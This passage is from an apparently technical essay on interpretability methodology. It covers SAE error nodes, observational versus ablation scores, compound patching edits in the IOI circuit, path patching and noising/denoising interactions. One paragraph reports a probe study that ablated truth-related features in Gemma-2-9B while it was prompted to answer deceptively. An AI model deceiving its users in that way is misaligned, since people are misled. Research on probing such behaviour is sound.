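where each f is a feature's activation, each v is its direction, b is a constant and ε is the SAE error. In their SAEs the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x.

Later layers receive the reconstruction error together with everything else in x. If the error contains a signal that two later features depend on, those features will rise and fall together without any named feature causing this. A researcher whose graph contains only features may then draw an edge between the two, or trace both to an earlier feature that happens to correlate with the error. The error is a hidden common cause in the sense that nobody has named its contents. But researchers can compute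 it exactly by subtracting the reconstruction from the activation, which they can't do for an unmeasured cause in medicine, and they can also patch it.

Marks and colleagues therefore gave each error its own node in the graph. As with features, they estimated how much patching each error node would change the output, and kept the nodes with large effects. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model, circuits with fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the behaviour, whereas circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. The comparison favours the feature circuits, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because an error node is an entire vector and a neuron is a single number. Removing the error nodes for attention and MLP outputs did some damage, but performance collapsed when they removed those for the residual stream. The circuit therefore depended partly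 on information that the SAEs had failed to capture.

Newer tools keep error nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026), a circuit tracer for image-generating diffusion models, has separate nodes for reconstruction errors and truncation errors, and merges each kind across positions to keep the graph readable. An error node can show how much influence is unexplained at a given layer, but it may combine many unrelated signals.

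Researchers also differ in how they handle the SAE's reconstruction error when they edit features. Guo and colleagues kept the error when they changed a feature. Deng and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, which discards the error at every layer they edited, so part of the change they measured may come from the missing error instead of the features.

### Scores as nominations

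Many researchers would reply that they use observational scores only to nominate candidates, which they then test by ablation or patching. *From Approximation to Emergence* likewise recommends using gradient-based attribution scores as a shortlist for such tests. On this view, a confounded correlation does little harm, since a wrongly nominated feature leads to one extra experiment. Guo and colleagues agree that observational scores remain useful for finding candidates.

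Some scores are better than others at identifying features with causal effects. Guo and colleagues used several rules to select sets of up to ten features, then ablated them on held-out prompts. Ablating the sets with the largest probe coefficients changed the answer's log-probability by an average of at most 0.03 standard deviations, compared with 0.3 to 2.2, depending on the model, for sets chosen by attribution. Attribution also beat plain correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. It had an advantage because it chose sets to maximise a first-order estimate of the effect being tested. Even so, its lead over FDFI was not statistically clear, so a careful observational method may be adequate for choosing which features to test, even though selecting those with large probe coefficients is not.

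Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar spread within a single probe. Their probe separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct's activations. Under a prompt that told the model to answer deceptively, they ablated sets of 16 features and counted how often the answer switched between "True" and "False":

- 17.6% for features chosen by their alignment with the probe and by how strongly they fire
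- 6.1% for the features best aligned with the probe, regardless of how strongly they fire
- 5.4% for the features with the largest gradients
- 0.8% for random features

Tiwari and colleagues found the best set without using the model's gradients, and it did about as well as removing the probe's whole direction (18.1%). The poor result for gradients does not contradict Guo and colleagues, whose attribution multiplies the gradient by the size of the edit. A feature can have a large gradient but be barely active, so that ablating it removes little.

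Other common criteria are weaker. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) found a rank correlation of 0.24 between how often features fire and their causal importance across 20 SAEs. The relationship was negative in three of the four SAE types. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) matched SAE features to known underlying features by the similarity of their directions. Closer matches generally did better under ablation, but one SAE feature with a similarity of 0.92, above the usual threshold for a match, never fired when the underlying feature was present on its own.

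Ablation can also confirm causal effects for features chosen from the weights. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) picked features whose directions match the embedding of a single token, without using activations. Ablating them significantly lowered that token's logit in 178 of 208 combinations of layer, model and SAE. But with one family of SAEs, the token nearly always returned to within a factor of two of its original rank, so a confirmed effect on the logit doesn't necessarily mean that the model depends on the feature.

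Testing a shortlist removes false candidates but does not find features the shortlist missed. Suppose that Y = 1.8A − 2B, with B = 0.9A + noise on recorded prompts as before. The fitted slope of Y on A is 1.8 − 2 × 0.9 = 0. A has a large effect on the output but no correlation with it, so a researcher who ablates only correlated features will never test A. Ablating a sample of low-scoring features would give some idea of how often this happens. The random sets in Tiwari and colleagues' study rarely changed an answer, which suggests that influential features are uncommon in that SAE, but a few sets of 16 give little evidence about which of its 16,384 features a ranking has missed.

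## Edits that change several signals at once

Ablation can show that a shortlisted head or feature affects the output, but researchers usually go on to say what signal the component carries. One vector can carry several. Suppose a head's output is

h = n·v + p·w

where v and w are fixed directions, and n and p are numbers that depend on the prompt. A researcher overwrites h with its value h′ from another prompt. If the logit difference responds in proportion to each signal, the measured effect is

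effect = α(n′ − n) + β(p′ − p)

An edit that changes two or more signals at once is a compound edit. When an edit to signal n may also change signal p, the experiment gives only one number, the total change in the output. Many combinations of α and β, the effects of n and p on the output, fit that number. The edit's effect is real, but the researcher can't attribute it to n alone unless p stayed the same or has no influence on the output.

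### Ambiguous manipulations, fat hands and versions of a treatment

The problem predates activation patching. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, imagine researchers who link total cholesterol to heart disease without knowing that it combines LDL, which causes the disease, and HDL, which prevents it. A person with a medium total may have high LDL and low HDL, or the reverse. In their invented numbers, the first combination gives a disease risk of 0.8 and the second a risk of 0.1, while the population's average risk is 0.48. "Set total cholesterol to medium" is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, because it doesn't specify the combination. A randomised trial would give a single figure that depended on the drug or diet used, and would not reveal that another drug might do the opposite. *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* adds that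 the ambiguity remains even without confounding or random error.

Spirtes and Scheines also describe a harmless case, in which the risk depends only on the total. Both combinations would then give the same risk, 0.3 in their example, and it wouldn't matter how a doctor reached the medium level. A compound edit is misleading only when the signals it combines affect the outcome differently. The same edit can be harmless for one outcome and ambiguous for another.

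In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines calls an intervention "fat-hand" if it affects the outcome by some route other than its target. If that route runs through a known variable Z, researchers can compare cases with the same Z, but the inference fails if the intervention affects the outcome directly. In the example of the head, n is the target and p is Z. To hold p fixed, researchers need donor prompts (which supply the replacement values) in which n changes and p doesn't. An experiment that uses only one kind of donor may not include any such prompts.

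Statisticians often avoid this problem by assuming that a treatment has only one version. *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment* (VanderWeele and Hernan, 2011) drops that assumption. In its example, patients receive the same operation from different surgeons, who may get different results. In a patching experiment, the versions are the donor prompts. The researcher knows exactly which prompt supplied each value, but creates ambiguity by giving all the versions the same name.

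### Name and position in the S-Inhibition Heads

A common corrupted prompt for the Mary-and-John sentence changes the second "John" to "Mary". This changes both which name is repeated and where that name first appears, from second in the list to first. The S-Inhibition Heads, which reduce the Name Movers' attention to the repeated name, pass on both pieces of information, so patching them from this prompt changes both signals at once.

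Wang and colleagues separated the two signals by patching the outputs of all four heads together, using six kinds of donor prompt. In the examples below, the prompt under test is always the original Mary-and-John sentence.

| Example of a donor prompt | Name signal | Position signal | Logit difference after patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John … John gave | original | original | 3.55 |
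| When Anna and Paul … Paul gave | unrelated | original | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary … Mary gave | reversed | original | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary … John gave | original | reversed | −0.99 |
| When Paul and Anna … Paul gave | unrelated | reversed | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John … Mary gave | reversed | reversed | −3.16 |

The last donor, which reverses both the name and the position, lowers the logit difference by 6.71. Reversing the name alone lowers it by 1.78, about a quarter as much, and reversing the position alone lowers it by 4.54. A researcher who used only the last donor, and who believed that the heads pass on a name, would wrongly attribute the whole drop to the name.

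The two effects nearly add up. Reversing the position costs between 4.41 and 4.93, whichever name signal accompanies it. Wang and colleagues summarise all six results as

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

where a signal counts as 1 if it is original, −1 if reversed and 0 if unrelated. The average error is 7% of the original logit difference. If the signals had interacted strongly, no such split would exist, and the effect of reversing the name would have depended on the position signal.

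Wang and colleagues originally found these heads by patching from prompts with three unrelated names. Those prompts contain no repetition, so they remove both signals. They are therefore useful for locating the heads but not for working out what the heads pass on.

The position signal may also combine several signals. When Wang and colleagues used donors with a longer opening, which moved both occurrences of the repeated name by the same amount, the logit difference hardly changed (3.57, against 3.56 before patching). The heads therefore don't seem to encode an absolute position, and Wang and colleagues expect that most of the signal is the distance between the two occurrences. But a longer opening also leaves the order of the names unchanged, so the heads might instead encode "the second name in the list". These experiments also don't show how the four heads divide the signals between them.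 Well-chosen prompts can separate the signals a researcher has thought of, but any others still change together.

### A nearly constant signal that looks causal

Zero ablation is also a compound edit, because it removes both the component's average output and the part specific to the current prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives an example in which removing the average accounts for essentially the whole effect.

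The first of Yavuz's two studies tested Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight language model, on ten questions about capital cities. Each question had two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", and the outcome was the logit of the correct letter minus the logit of the wrong one, called the margin. Yavuz ranked the MLP neurons in two layers by activation times gradient, which estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero, and then measured that effect for each neuron. The final group was the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by the estimate. All edits applied only to the last token of the prompt.

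Zeroing the 12 neurons lowered the margin by 27%, and the group passed the usual checks:

- Zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers barely changed the margin.
- Across all 4,096 subsets of the group, the effect was almost exactly the sum of the single-neuron effects (R² = 0.99).
- The effects of the subsets on rephrased questions had rank correlations of 0.96 to 1.00 with their effects on the original questions.
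- One neuron in layer 14 had the largest effect on all ten questions, even after Yavuz swapped the options.
- The same 12 neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

Yavuz then replaced the neurons' values with their values from other capital questions, and the margin changed by 1% or less. The result was the same whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one, and also when Yavuz used the average over other questions. The neurons were evidently not carrying the name of the city or the letter of the answer.

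Their activations barely changed from question to question. The median magnitude was 2.53, and the median deviation from a neuron's own average was 0.12. Setting a typical neuron to zero therefore moved it about 20 times as far from its average as it normally varies.

A small example shows how a constant can matter so much. Let S be +1 when A is the correct letter and −1 when B is, and let the model's preference for A over B be

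Y = C × S

where C is 1 on every question. Setting C to zero removes the preference entirely, while replacing C with its value from another question changes nothing. The ablation effect also carries over perfectly to new questions, precisely because C is the same everywhere. C has a real causal role, since the model can't answer without it, but all the information about the answer is in S.

Something similar probably happens in Qwen3-0.6B. The margin fell by similar amounts across the questions, and the same neuron still had the largest effect when the order of the options was reversed. If the neurons only pushed the model towards "A", they would have helped when A was correct and hurt when B was. The results suggest that later layers combine the constant with a signal about the answer, although Yavuz did not trace how.

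The random control could not have revealed the problem, because it tests only whether any 12 neurons would have the same effect. Yavuz's selection method also favours neurons with large constant activations, because it scores neurons by activation times gradient, which grows with the activation. Replacing the activations with those from other questions is a better test of content. This test can give a positive result, since the same kind of replacement did disrupt the answers in Yavuz's second study, on two-step questions.

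The neurons may still carry information that all the tested questions share. Every prompt had the same format, the same kind of subject and three worked examples, so the neurons could signal "answer with a letter" or "this is about capitals". If so, replacing their values with values from ordinary prose might have a large effect. Yavuz therefore claims only to have found no evidence of question-specific content on the tested questions, and the tests used one task and one small model.

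### Concepts that always change together

Researchers can construct prompts that change a name without changing its position, but isolating a broader concept may be much harder. If every negative review in a dataset is about a hotel and every positive one is about a film, no choice of donors from that dataset will separate sentiment from topic.

Joshi and colleagues used the same pair of concepts to point out that learning the variables from such data does not avoid the problem. They discuss the sparse shift autoencoder, a variant of the SAE that learns from pairs of texts differing in an unknown number of concepts. With enough variety among the pairs, it provably recovers the concepts that changed, except for their order and scale. An ordinary SAE has no such guarantee even when the data are varied, because several sets of sparse features can fit the same activations about equally well.

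Another option is to edit only part of an activation. In subspace patching, the new activation is

x + P(x′ − x)

where x′ is the donor's activation and P is a projection that keeps only the part of the difference lying in a few chosen directions. Everything at right angles to those directions keeps its original value. Researchers can learn P by searching for directions whose replacement produces the output they expect. But if every donor in the training set reverses both name and position, a subspace containing both signals will do at least as well as one containing only the name. To isolate the name, the training set needs donors that change each signal separately, together with the correct expected output for each. The learned subspace can then save the researcher from having to find the directions by hand, but it doesn't replace the well-designed prompts.

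Even correctly identified features can interfere with each other if their directions overlap. Suppose two directions of unit length have a cosine similarity of 0.3. Adding 10 along one raises the reading along the other by 3. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to reduce this by training an SAE with a penalty on overlapping directions. They then fixed those directions inside Gemma 2 2B and fine-tuned the model around them on mathematics problems. For a simplified linear model, they prove an upper bound on the average distortion from an edit. The part of the bound due to the edit itself grows with

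δ²(d − 1)μ

where δ is the size of the edit, d the number of features and μ the average squared overlap between them.

To test the method, Miller and colleagues replaced the feature for one man's name with the feature for another in 3,960 combinations of names and word problems. The new name appeared in the answer 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty and 62.2% of the time without one. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same.

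This is good evidence that the swaps worked more often, but weaker evidence that they changed nothing else. One measure of isolation was the share of the original answer that remained, in the same order, in the edited one. It rose from 0.763 without a penalty to 0.773 with the strongest penalty, but fell to 0.746 and 0.730 with the two weaker ones. As Miller and colleagues acknowledge, accuracy isn't a demanding test either, since a person's name has no bearing on the arithmetic. Because they fine-tuned the model, the results don't show how cleanly anyone can edit the original Gemma.

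Orthogonality also can't separate two concepts that already share a direction. If sentiment and topic always occur together, the SAE may learn one feature for both, however little that feature overlaps with the others. An example from Miller and colleagues suggests that a label can easily miss part of what a feature does. The text that most strongly activated one feature was about aquariums and fish tanks. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with this one, the model solved the same problem about a character called "Aquaman".

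### When a compound effect is enough

A compound effect is still a true causal effect, and knowing it is enough to answer some questions. Epidemiologists have argued over a similar point about obesity. A post on the blog *Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice* quotes Hernan and Taubman's objection that studies of obesity and mortality do not specify which interventions on body mass index they compare. By contrast, Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, starts from the point that factors nobody can manipulate still have consequences.

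VanderWeele and Hernan offer a way to reconcile the two positions. The average effect of an operation across surgeons is a legitimate causal effect, even if nobody recorded who operated on whom, but it is specific to the mix of surgeons in the study. Even if surgery does better than the alternative on average, a rarely used version of the alternative might do better than surgery.

Likewise, the last row of the IOI table fully supports the claim that replacing the S-Inhibition Heads' outputs with outputs from "Mary gave" prompts reverses GPT-2 small's preference on the tested prompts. Someone can use the same edit to produce that reversal without knowing which signal was responsible. Joshi and colleagues similarly suggest that steering a model may work even when related concepts remain mixed together, but that editing a particular piece of knowledge requires them to be separate.

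The compound effect does not support the claim that these heads send the Name Movers the *name* to avoid. Rankings of components are also unreliable, because they depend on which signal the donor changes. If one head carries only the name and another only the position, donors that change only the name make the first head look important and the second idle, and donors that change only the position reverse the ranking.

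A researcher can check whether a label is too broad by running several edits that fit it. If they all have the same effect, the differences between them don't matter for that outcome, as when only total cholesterol affects the risk. "Reversing the repetition signal" fails this check in the IOI circuit. Reversing the name, the position or both gives logit differences of 1.77, −0.99 and −3.16, respectively, so even which name the model prefers depends on the edit.

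## Shared inputs, bypass paths and edge knockout

An edit that changes only one signal can still affect the output by several routes. When a researcher patches an S-Inhibition Head, the new value reaches the Name Movers, the Negative Name Movers, the later MLPs and the unembedding. A circuit diagram represents a narrower claim, that a signal travels along particular arrows. To test one arrow, a researcher has to change only what one component sends to another. Statisticians defined the effect this experiment measures long before anyone ran it on a transformer.

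### Total, direct and indirect effects

*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; the paper dates from 2001) uses the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients with headaches take aspirin, which may itself affect recovery.

- The total effect of the drug is the change in recovery when patients take it and their aspirin use responds as it normally would.
- The direct effect is the change when patients take the drug but their aspirin use does not respond. An experimenter can give everyone the same chosen dose of aspirin (the controlled direct effect) or give each patient the dose they would have taken without the drug (the natural direct effect).
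- The indirect effect is the change when patients don't take the drug but take as much aspirin as they would have taken with it.

The indirect effect has no controlled version, because no fixed dose of aspirin switches off the drug's own action.

The natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect in a linear system, but they need not in a nonlinear one. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin, so that recovery = drug × aspirin, where each is 0 or 1. The total effect is 1, but the natural direct effect is 1 × 0 − 0 = 0 and the indirect effect is 0 × 1 − 0 = 0. If the experimenter gives everyone aspirin, the controlled direct effect is 1.

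In a network, the prompt corresponds to the drug, and the component under study corresponds to aspirin. The bypass, which consists of all routes from the prompt to the output that avoid the component, corresponds to the drug's own action.

A path-specific effect extends the same idea to any set of paths. To measure it, the experimenter changes the prompt, lets the change pass along the chosen arrows, and gives every other arrow the value its source node had before the change. In a network, this takes two ordinary runs to store the values and a third to combine them.

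### One signal with two readers

Suppose that a component A and a later component B both read a signal U from the residual stream. U is +1 on the clean prompt and −1 on the corrupted one. A copies U, and the output is Y = A + B. In an "unlinked" network, B ignores A. In a "linked" network, B also reads A's output:

Unlinked: B = 2.5U
Linked: B = 2U + 0.5A

A equals U on every ordinary prompt, so B is 2.5U in both networks and Y is 3.5 on the clean prompt. The experiments below start from the clean run and patch in corrupted values.

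| Measurement | Unlinked | Linked |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of B on A in recordings | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Fall in Y when A changes everywhere | 2 | 3 |
| Fall in Y when B changes | 5 | 5 |
| Fall in Y when only A's signal to B changes | 0 | 1 |

A and B are perfectly correlated in both networks. In the unlinked network, U causes all of the correlation, which is confounding in the strict sense.

Patching A correctly measures its total effect, but a fall of 3 doesn't show how much of that effect went through B. Patching B doesn't show this either, because most or all of B's signal comes directly from U. A researcher who saw that both components matter and always vary together might draw an arrow from A to B, which would be wrong in the unlinked network. Only the edge knockout, in the last row, measures the connection from A to B.

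In a network this small, the researcher could also patch A and check whether B's value changes. If there were more components between them, a change in B would not show that A affected it directly. Wang and colleagues' path patching freezes the other heads but not the MLPs, so an arrow between two heads in the IOI diagram may include processing by several MLPs. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) leaves the other components unfrozen. Its score covers everything one head contributes to the output through another, and the paper notes that this does not establish direct communication between the two.

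A signal's effect can also depend on which input of the receiver it enters. Wang and colleagues found that Duplicate Token Heads 0.1 and 3.0 support the right answer through the S-Inhibition Heads' values, the information those heads copy. Their effect through the same heads' keys, which help determine where the S-Inhibition Heads attend, has the opposite sign. Patching a Duplicate Token Head as a whole gives only the net effect. Wang and colleagues found three other heads in the circuit, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, only when they tested the keys separately.

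Automatic circuit searches also rely on edge knockouts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes one called ACDC. ACDC works backwards from the output, replaces the signal on one edge at a time, and deletes the edge if the task score changes by less than a set threshold. If either of two edges is enough to produce the answer, replacing the signal on the first one tested doesn't affect the score, so ACDC deletes that edge. The other edge then becomes essential and stays, so the order of testing determines which of the two ends up in the final circuit.

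### Giving every path its own copy of the input

An edge knockout applies to one connection, but a claim about a circuit concerns whole paths. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, generalised the method to any set of paths. Paths share components, so changing a component for one path changes it for the others. Their solution, Treeify, duplicates every shared component until each path from the input to the output has its own copy of the input.

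They illustrate it with a network of two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to the running sum:

s = x + f₀(x),  output = s + f₁(s)

Writing this out in full and giving each occurrence of x its own number yields

output = f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

If all four copies equal x, nothing has changed. To test the path through both layers, the experimenter changes only x₃.

Suppose f₀ doubles its input, f₁ squares its input, the original x is 1 and the replacement is 0. The output is normally 3² + 2 + 1 = 12.

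| Path | Copy set to 0 | Output | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through f₀ and f₁ | x₃ | 4 | 8 |
| Through f₁ only | x₂ | 7 | 5 |
| Through f₀ only | x₁ | 10 | 2 |
| Through neither | x₀ | 11 | 1 |

Ordinary patching of f₀ would lower the output by 10 but would not show that 8 of that passed through f₁. The path effects add up to 16, but changing the whole input lowers the output by only 12. The excess arises inside f₁, where two of the paths meet. Setting x₂ and x₃ to 0 together lowers the output by 9, although their separate effects add up to 13. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) analyses the same discrepancy for any two edges that enter the same input of a component.

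The number of paths grows exponentially with depth. At each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path has 13 options for attention (one of 12 heads or a skip) and two for the MLP (through it or around it). That makes 26¹² paths, or about 10¹⁷, before counting token positions. Researchers don't need to build the whole tree, because copies of a component that receive the same inputs have the same value.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the patched output is a deterministic version of Pearl's path-specific effect. They used the method to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. Induction heads continue repeated text. If "Nathan" has already appeared, they help the model complete a new "N" with "athan". In the simplest version of the account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. An induction head then finds a token whose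 mark matches the current token, and copies the token it found.

This simple account includes only a few paths into the induction heads. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues kept those paths intact and fed unrelated text into all the others. The account scored 28.2%, on a scale where 0% means it does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant and 100% means the patched model has the same loss as the original on every token.

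Much of the shortfall came from a shared input. The current token reaches an induction head both directly from the residual stream and through first-layer heads that attend to their own position. Adding such paths raised the score to 48.6%. Letting the heads match slightly longer patterns raised it to 55.2%. Adding paths through which one of the two induction heads could repeat earlier words, whether or not a pattern matched, raised it to 73.5%.

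A high score still shows only that the chosen paths are enough. If five identical components vote on the answer, any three of them score 100%, even though the other two also vote. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues acknowledge this with a similar example.

### The recanting witness

In the linked network, knocking out the edge from A to B uses two values of U. The signal from A to B reflects U = −1, while B's own input from U stays at +1. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl (2005), in *Identifiability of Path-Specific Effects*, call a variable in this position a recanting witness. Such a variable lies on an active route from the cause to the outcome and also has a route to the outcome that the experimenter has blocked. The name refers to a witness who changes their story, because the variable has a different value for each route.

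One example concerns AZT, an early AIDS drug that can cause pneumonia and severe headaches. Doctors treat the pneumonia with antibiotics, and patients take painkillers for the headaches. AZT, pneumonia, antibiotics and painkillers all affect survival directly, but headaches affect it only by leading patients to take painkillers.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how AZT would affect survival if patients received only the antibiotics they would have received without it. Pneumonia is then a recanting witness, because it has to take its value under AZT when it affects survival directly and its value without AZT when it affects antibiotic use. The same problem doesn't arise for painkillers. Headaches affect survival only through painkiller use, so the researcher can block the whole route at its start, where AZT affects headaches.

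A recanting witness is a problem because the answer depends on what would happen to the same patient in both conditions. Suppose experiments show that one third of patients get pneumonia without AZT and two thirds get it with AZT. There are at least two explanations:

- One third get pneumonia either way, one third get it only with AZT, and one third never get it.
- Two thirds get it only with AZT, and the remaining third get it only without AZT.

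No randomised trial can distinguish these, because each patient is in only one group. Avin and colleagues built two models with this structure that give the same results in every experiment, although one path-specific probability is 5/6 in one model and 1 in the other. They proved that experiments can never identify a path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness. Experiments do identify the effect if there is no recanting witness and there are no hidden common causes.

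*Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) states the condition as a rule that each arrow leaving the treatment may carry only one treatment value. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) considers a cause with four routes to an outcome and notes that, when there is a recanting witness, researchers generally need stronger assumptions to identify the effects along two of them.

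In a transformer, the residual stream creates a recanting witness for every component. The stream just before a component reaches the output through that component and by at least one other path, because the skip connection carries the same stream past it. To isolate the effect through the component, the experimenter has to give the component the stream from one prompt while the bypass carries the stream from another. In medicine, this requirement would usually make the effect unidentifiable. The stream also fits the definition of a confounder, since it influences both the component and the output.

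The identification problem disappears for a network, because an experimenter can run both prompts and send each value of the stream where it is needed. The experimenter must still choose whether the bypass reflects the clean or the corrupted prompt. Because transformers aren't linear, this choice may change the component's effect. It would make no difference in a linear model, where Avin and colleagues mention that the identification problem doesn't arise either.

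### The interaction effect

This choice is opposite for noising and denoising. Vaidyanathan and colleagues work out the consequences using four runs. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, and M(a) and M(a′) the component's outputs on them. Y(a, M(a′)) is the result on the clean prompt with M(a′) patched in.

PIE = Y(a′, M(a)) − Y(a′)
NIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′))
INT = NIE − PIE = Y(a) − Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′, M(a)) + Y(a′)

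Denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE), the component's effect while the bypass is corrupted. Noising measures its effect while the bypass is clean, here called the natural indirect effect (NIE). The difference between the two is the interaction effect (INT), the part of the component's measured effect that depends on the state of the rest of the network. Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the quantity called the PIE here.

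The logic gates that Heimersheim and Nanda used to compare noising with denoising show how INT behaves. Let the component and the bypass each supply 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The output can be their OR, their AND or their average:

| | OR | AND | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y(a) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y(a′, M(a)) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y(a, M(a′)) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Y(a′) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
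| Denoising effect, PIE | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Noising effect, NIE | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Interaction, INT | −1 | +1 | 0 |

INT is negative where the bypass can replace the component, and positive where the component works only with the bypass. The patient who needs both the drug and aspirin is an AND case, and the interaction is the recovery that neither route explains alone.

The total effect is the sum of the PIE, INT and the pure direct effect, Y(a, M(a′)) − Y(a′), which is the bypass's effect while the component is corrupted. The sum is 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 for OR and 0 + 1 + 0 = 1 for AND.

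The decomposition requires a replacement value from a second prompt. Mean ablation uses an average that no prompt produces, so it has no corresponding PIE or INT.

### Why curvature matters

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also show what determines the size of the interaction. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δ_B the change in everything else in the residual stream at that point. Let Ψ be the function that turns the stream into the final score. Then

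INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · (largest curvature of Ψ)

H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of Ψ, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. Second derivatives measure how much the slope of Ψ in one direction changes as the stream moves in another. The interaction is therefore large only if the component changes a lot, the bypass changes a lot, and changing the bypass alters how sensitive the output is to the component.

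Suppose, for example, that Ψ(z) = z², z is 0 on the corrupted prompt, and on the clean prompt the component adds 1 and the bypass adds 2. The score is 0 with neither contribution, 1 with only the component's, 4 with only the bypass's, and 9 with both. Denoising the component therefore raises the score by 1, while noising it lowers the score by 5, so INT is 5 − 1 = 4. The formula gives the same answer, since the second derivative of z² is 2 and 1 × 2 × 2 = 4.

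INT is zero if the component or the bypass does not change between the prompts, or if their effects add up, as they do when Ψ is affine over the region. The bound may be far above the true value, and the fourth pass, where it can be run, gives INT exactly, so the bound is mainly useful for explaining why INT depends so much on the choice of prompts.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked components by NIE and by PIE across several tasks and models. The rank correlation between the two lists ranged from 0.10 to 0.996. The choice between noising and denoising therefore hardly changes the ranking in some settings, but in others the two methods produce almost unrelated rankings.

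Choosing prompts that keep INT small is not a general solution. On the IOI task, INT nearly vanished when the corrupted prompt replaced one name with another and stayed closely matched to the clean prompt. But a noising experiment with those prompts would have left all four Induction Heads out of the top 26. When the corrupted prompt used three unrelated names, one of those heads, 5.5, ranked second.

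### What each ranking misses in the IOI circuit

The detailed results come from 1,000 IOI prompts, each paired with a corrupted prompt that uses the same template and three unrelated names. The ranks below are among all 144 heads, from most helpful to most harmful.

| Head | Group | Denoising, PIE (rank) | Noising, NIE (rank) | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
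| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup Name Mover | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 4.11 | Previous Token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate Token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 8.6 | S-Inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 10.7 | Negative Name Mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

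Noising understates the importance of the heads that write the answer. Putting head 9.9's clean output into a corrupted run raises the logit difference by 2.575, but corrupting the head in a clean run lowers it by only 0.294. Head 9.6, the second-strongest Name Mover, ranks 142nd of 144 by noising, so a researcher who used only that method would list it among the heads that harm the task. The four Backup Name Movers that most resemble the main ones rank 4–12 by PIE but 15–128 by NIE.

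Denoising misses most of the heads that identify which name to avoid. The published circuit has 26 heads, and ranking heads by noising puts all nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token Heads in the top 26, while ranking by denoising puts only head 5.5 there. Head 8.6 ranks first by noising but 133rd by denoising.

The design of the experiment probably explains this. The corrupted prompt contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so a signal from the clean prompt about which name to avoid has nothing to act on. Head 9.9 doesn't have this problem because its clean output already contains "Mary".

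Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that INT therefore carries information about a head's function. It is negative for the Name Movers and most of their backups, and positive for the heads that detect the repetition. But the sign alone can't identify a function, because the Negative Name Movers also have positive INT and their role is quite different.

In all 36 pairings of an S-Inhibition Head with a Duplicate Token, Induction or Previous Token Head, each head mattered less once the other was removed, as one would expect if one supplies the other's input. Removing the S-Inhibition Heads also reduces the effect of the Negative Name Movers, but that effect is harmful. Without head 8.6, the harm done by head 10.7 falls from 1.25 to 0.62.

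The PIE also varied a lot across prompts, with a standard deviation larger than its average for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads. With 1,000 prompts, the averages are still precise, but they are poor predictors of what a head does on a particular sentence.

### Removing every head costs less than removing the circuit

Interactions also affect tests of whole circuits. On the same 1,000 pairs, Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 26 circuit heads with their values from the corrupted prompts, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they replaced the outputs of all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. Replacing all 144 caused the smaller drop on 860 of the 1,000 pairs, so a few unusual prompts can't account for the result.

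The explanation lies in the 118 heads outside the circuit. While the circuit is intact, replacing those heads lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. Once the circuit is gone, replacing them *raises* it by 1.08, so they have been pushing the model towards the wrong name. The interaction between the two groups is the difference:

3.68 ≈ 4.75 + 1.44 − 2.52

GPT-2 small's normal logit difference on this task is about 3.6. Replacing every head removes almost all of the model's preference, while replacing only the circuit leaves a preference for "John". Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a similar result that Shi and colleagues obtained in 2024 with edge knockouts.

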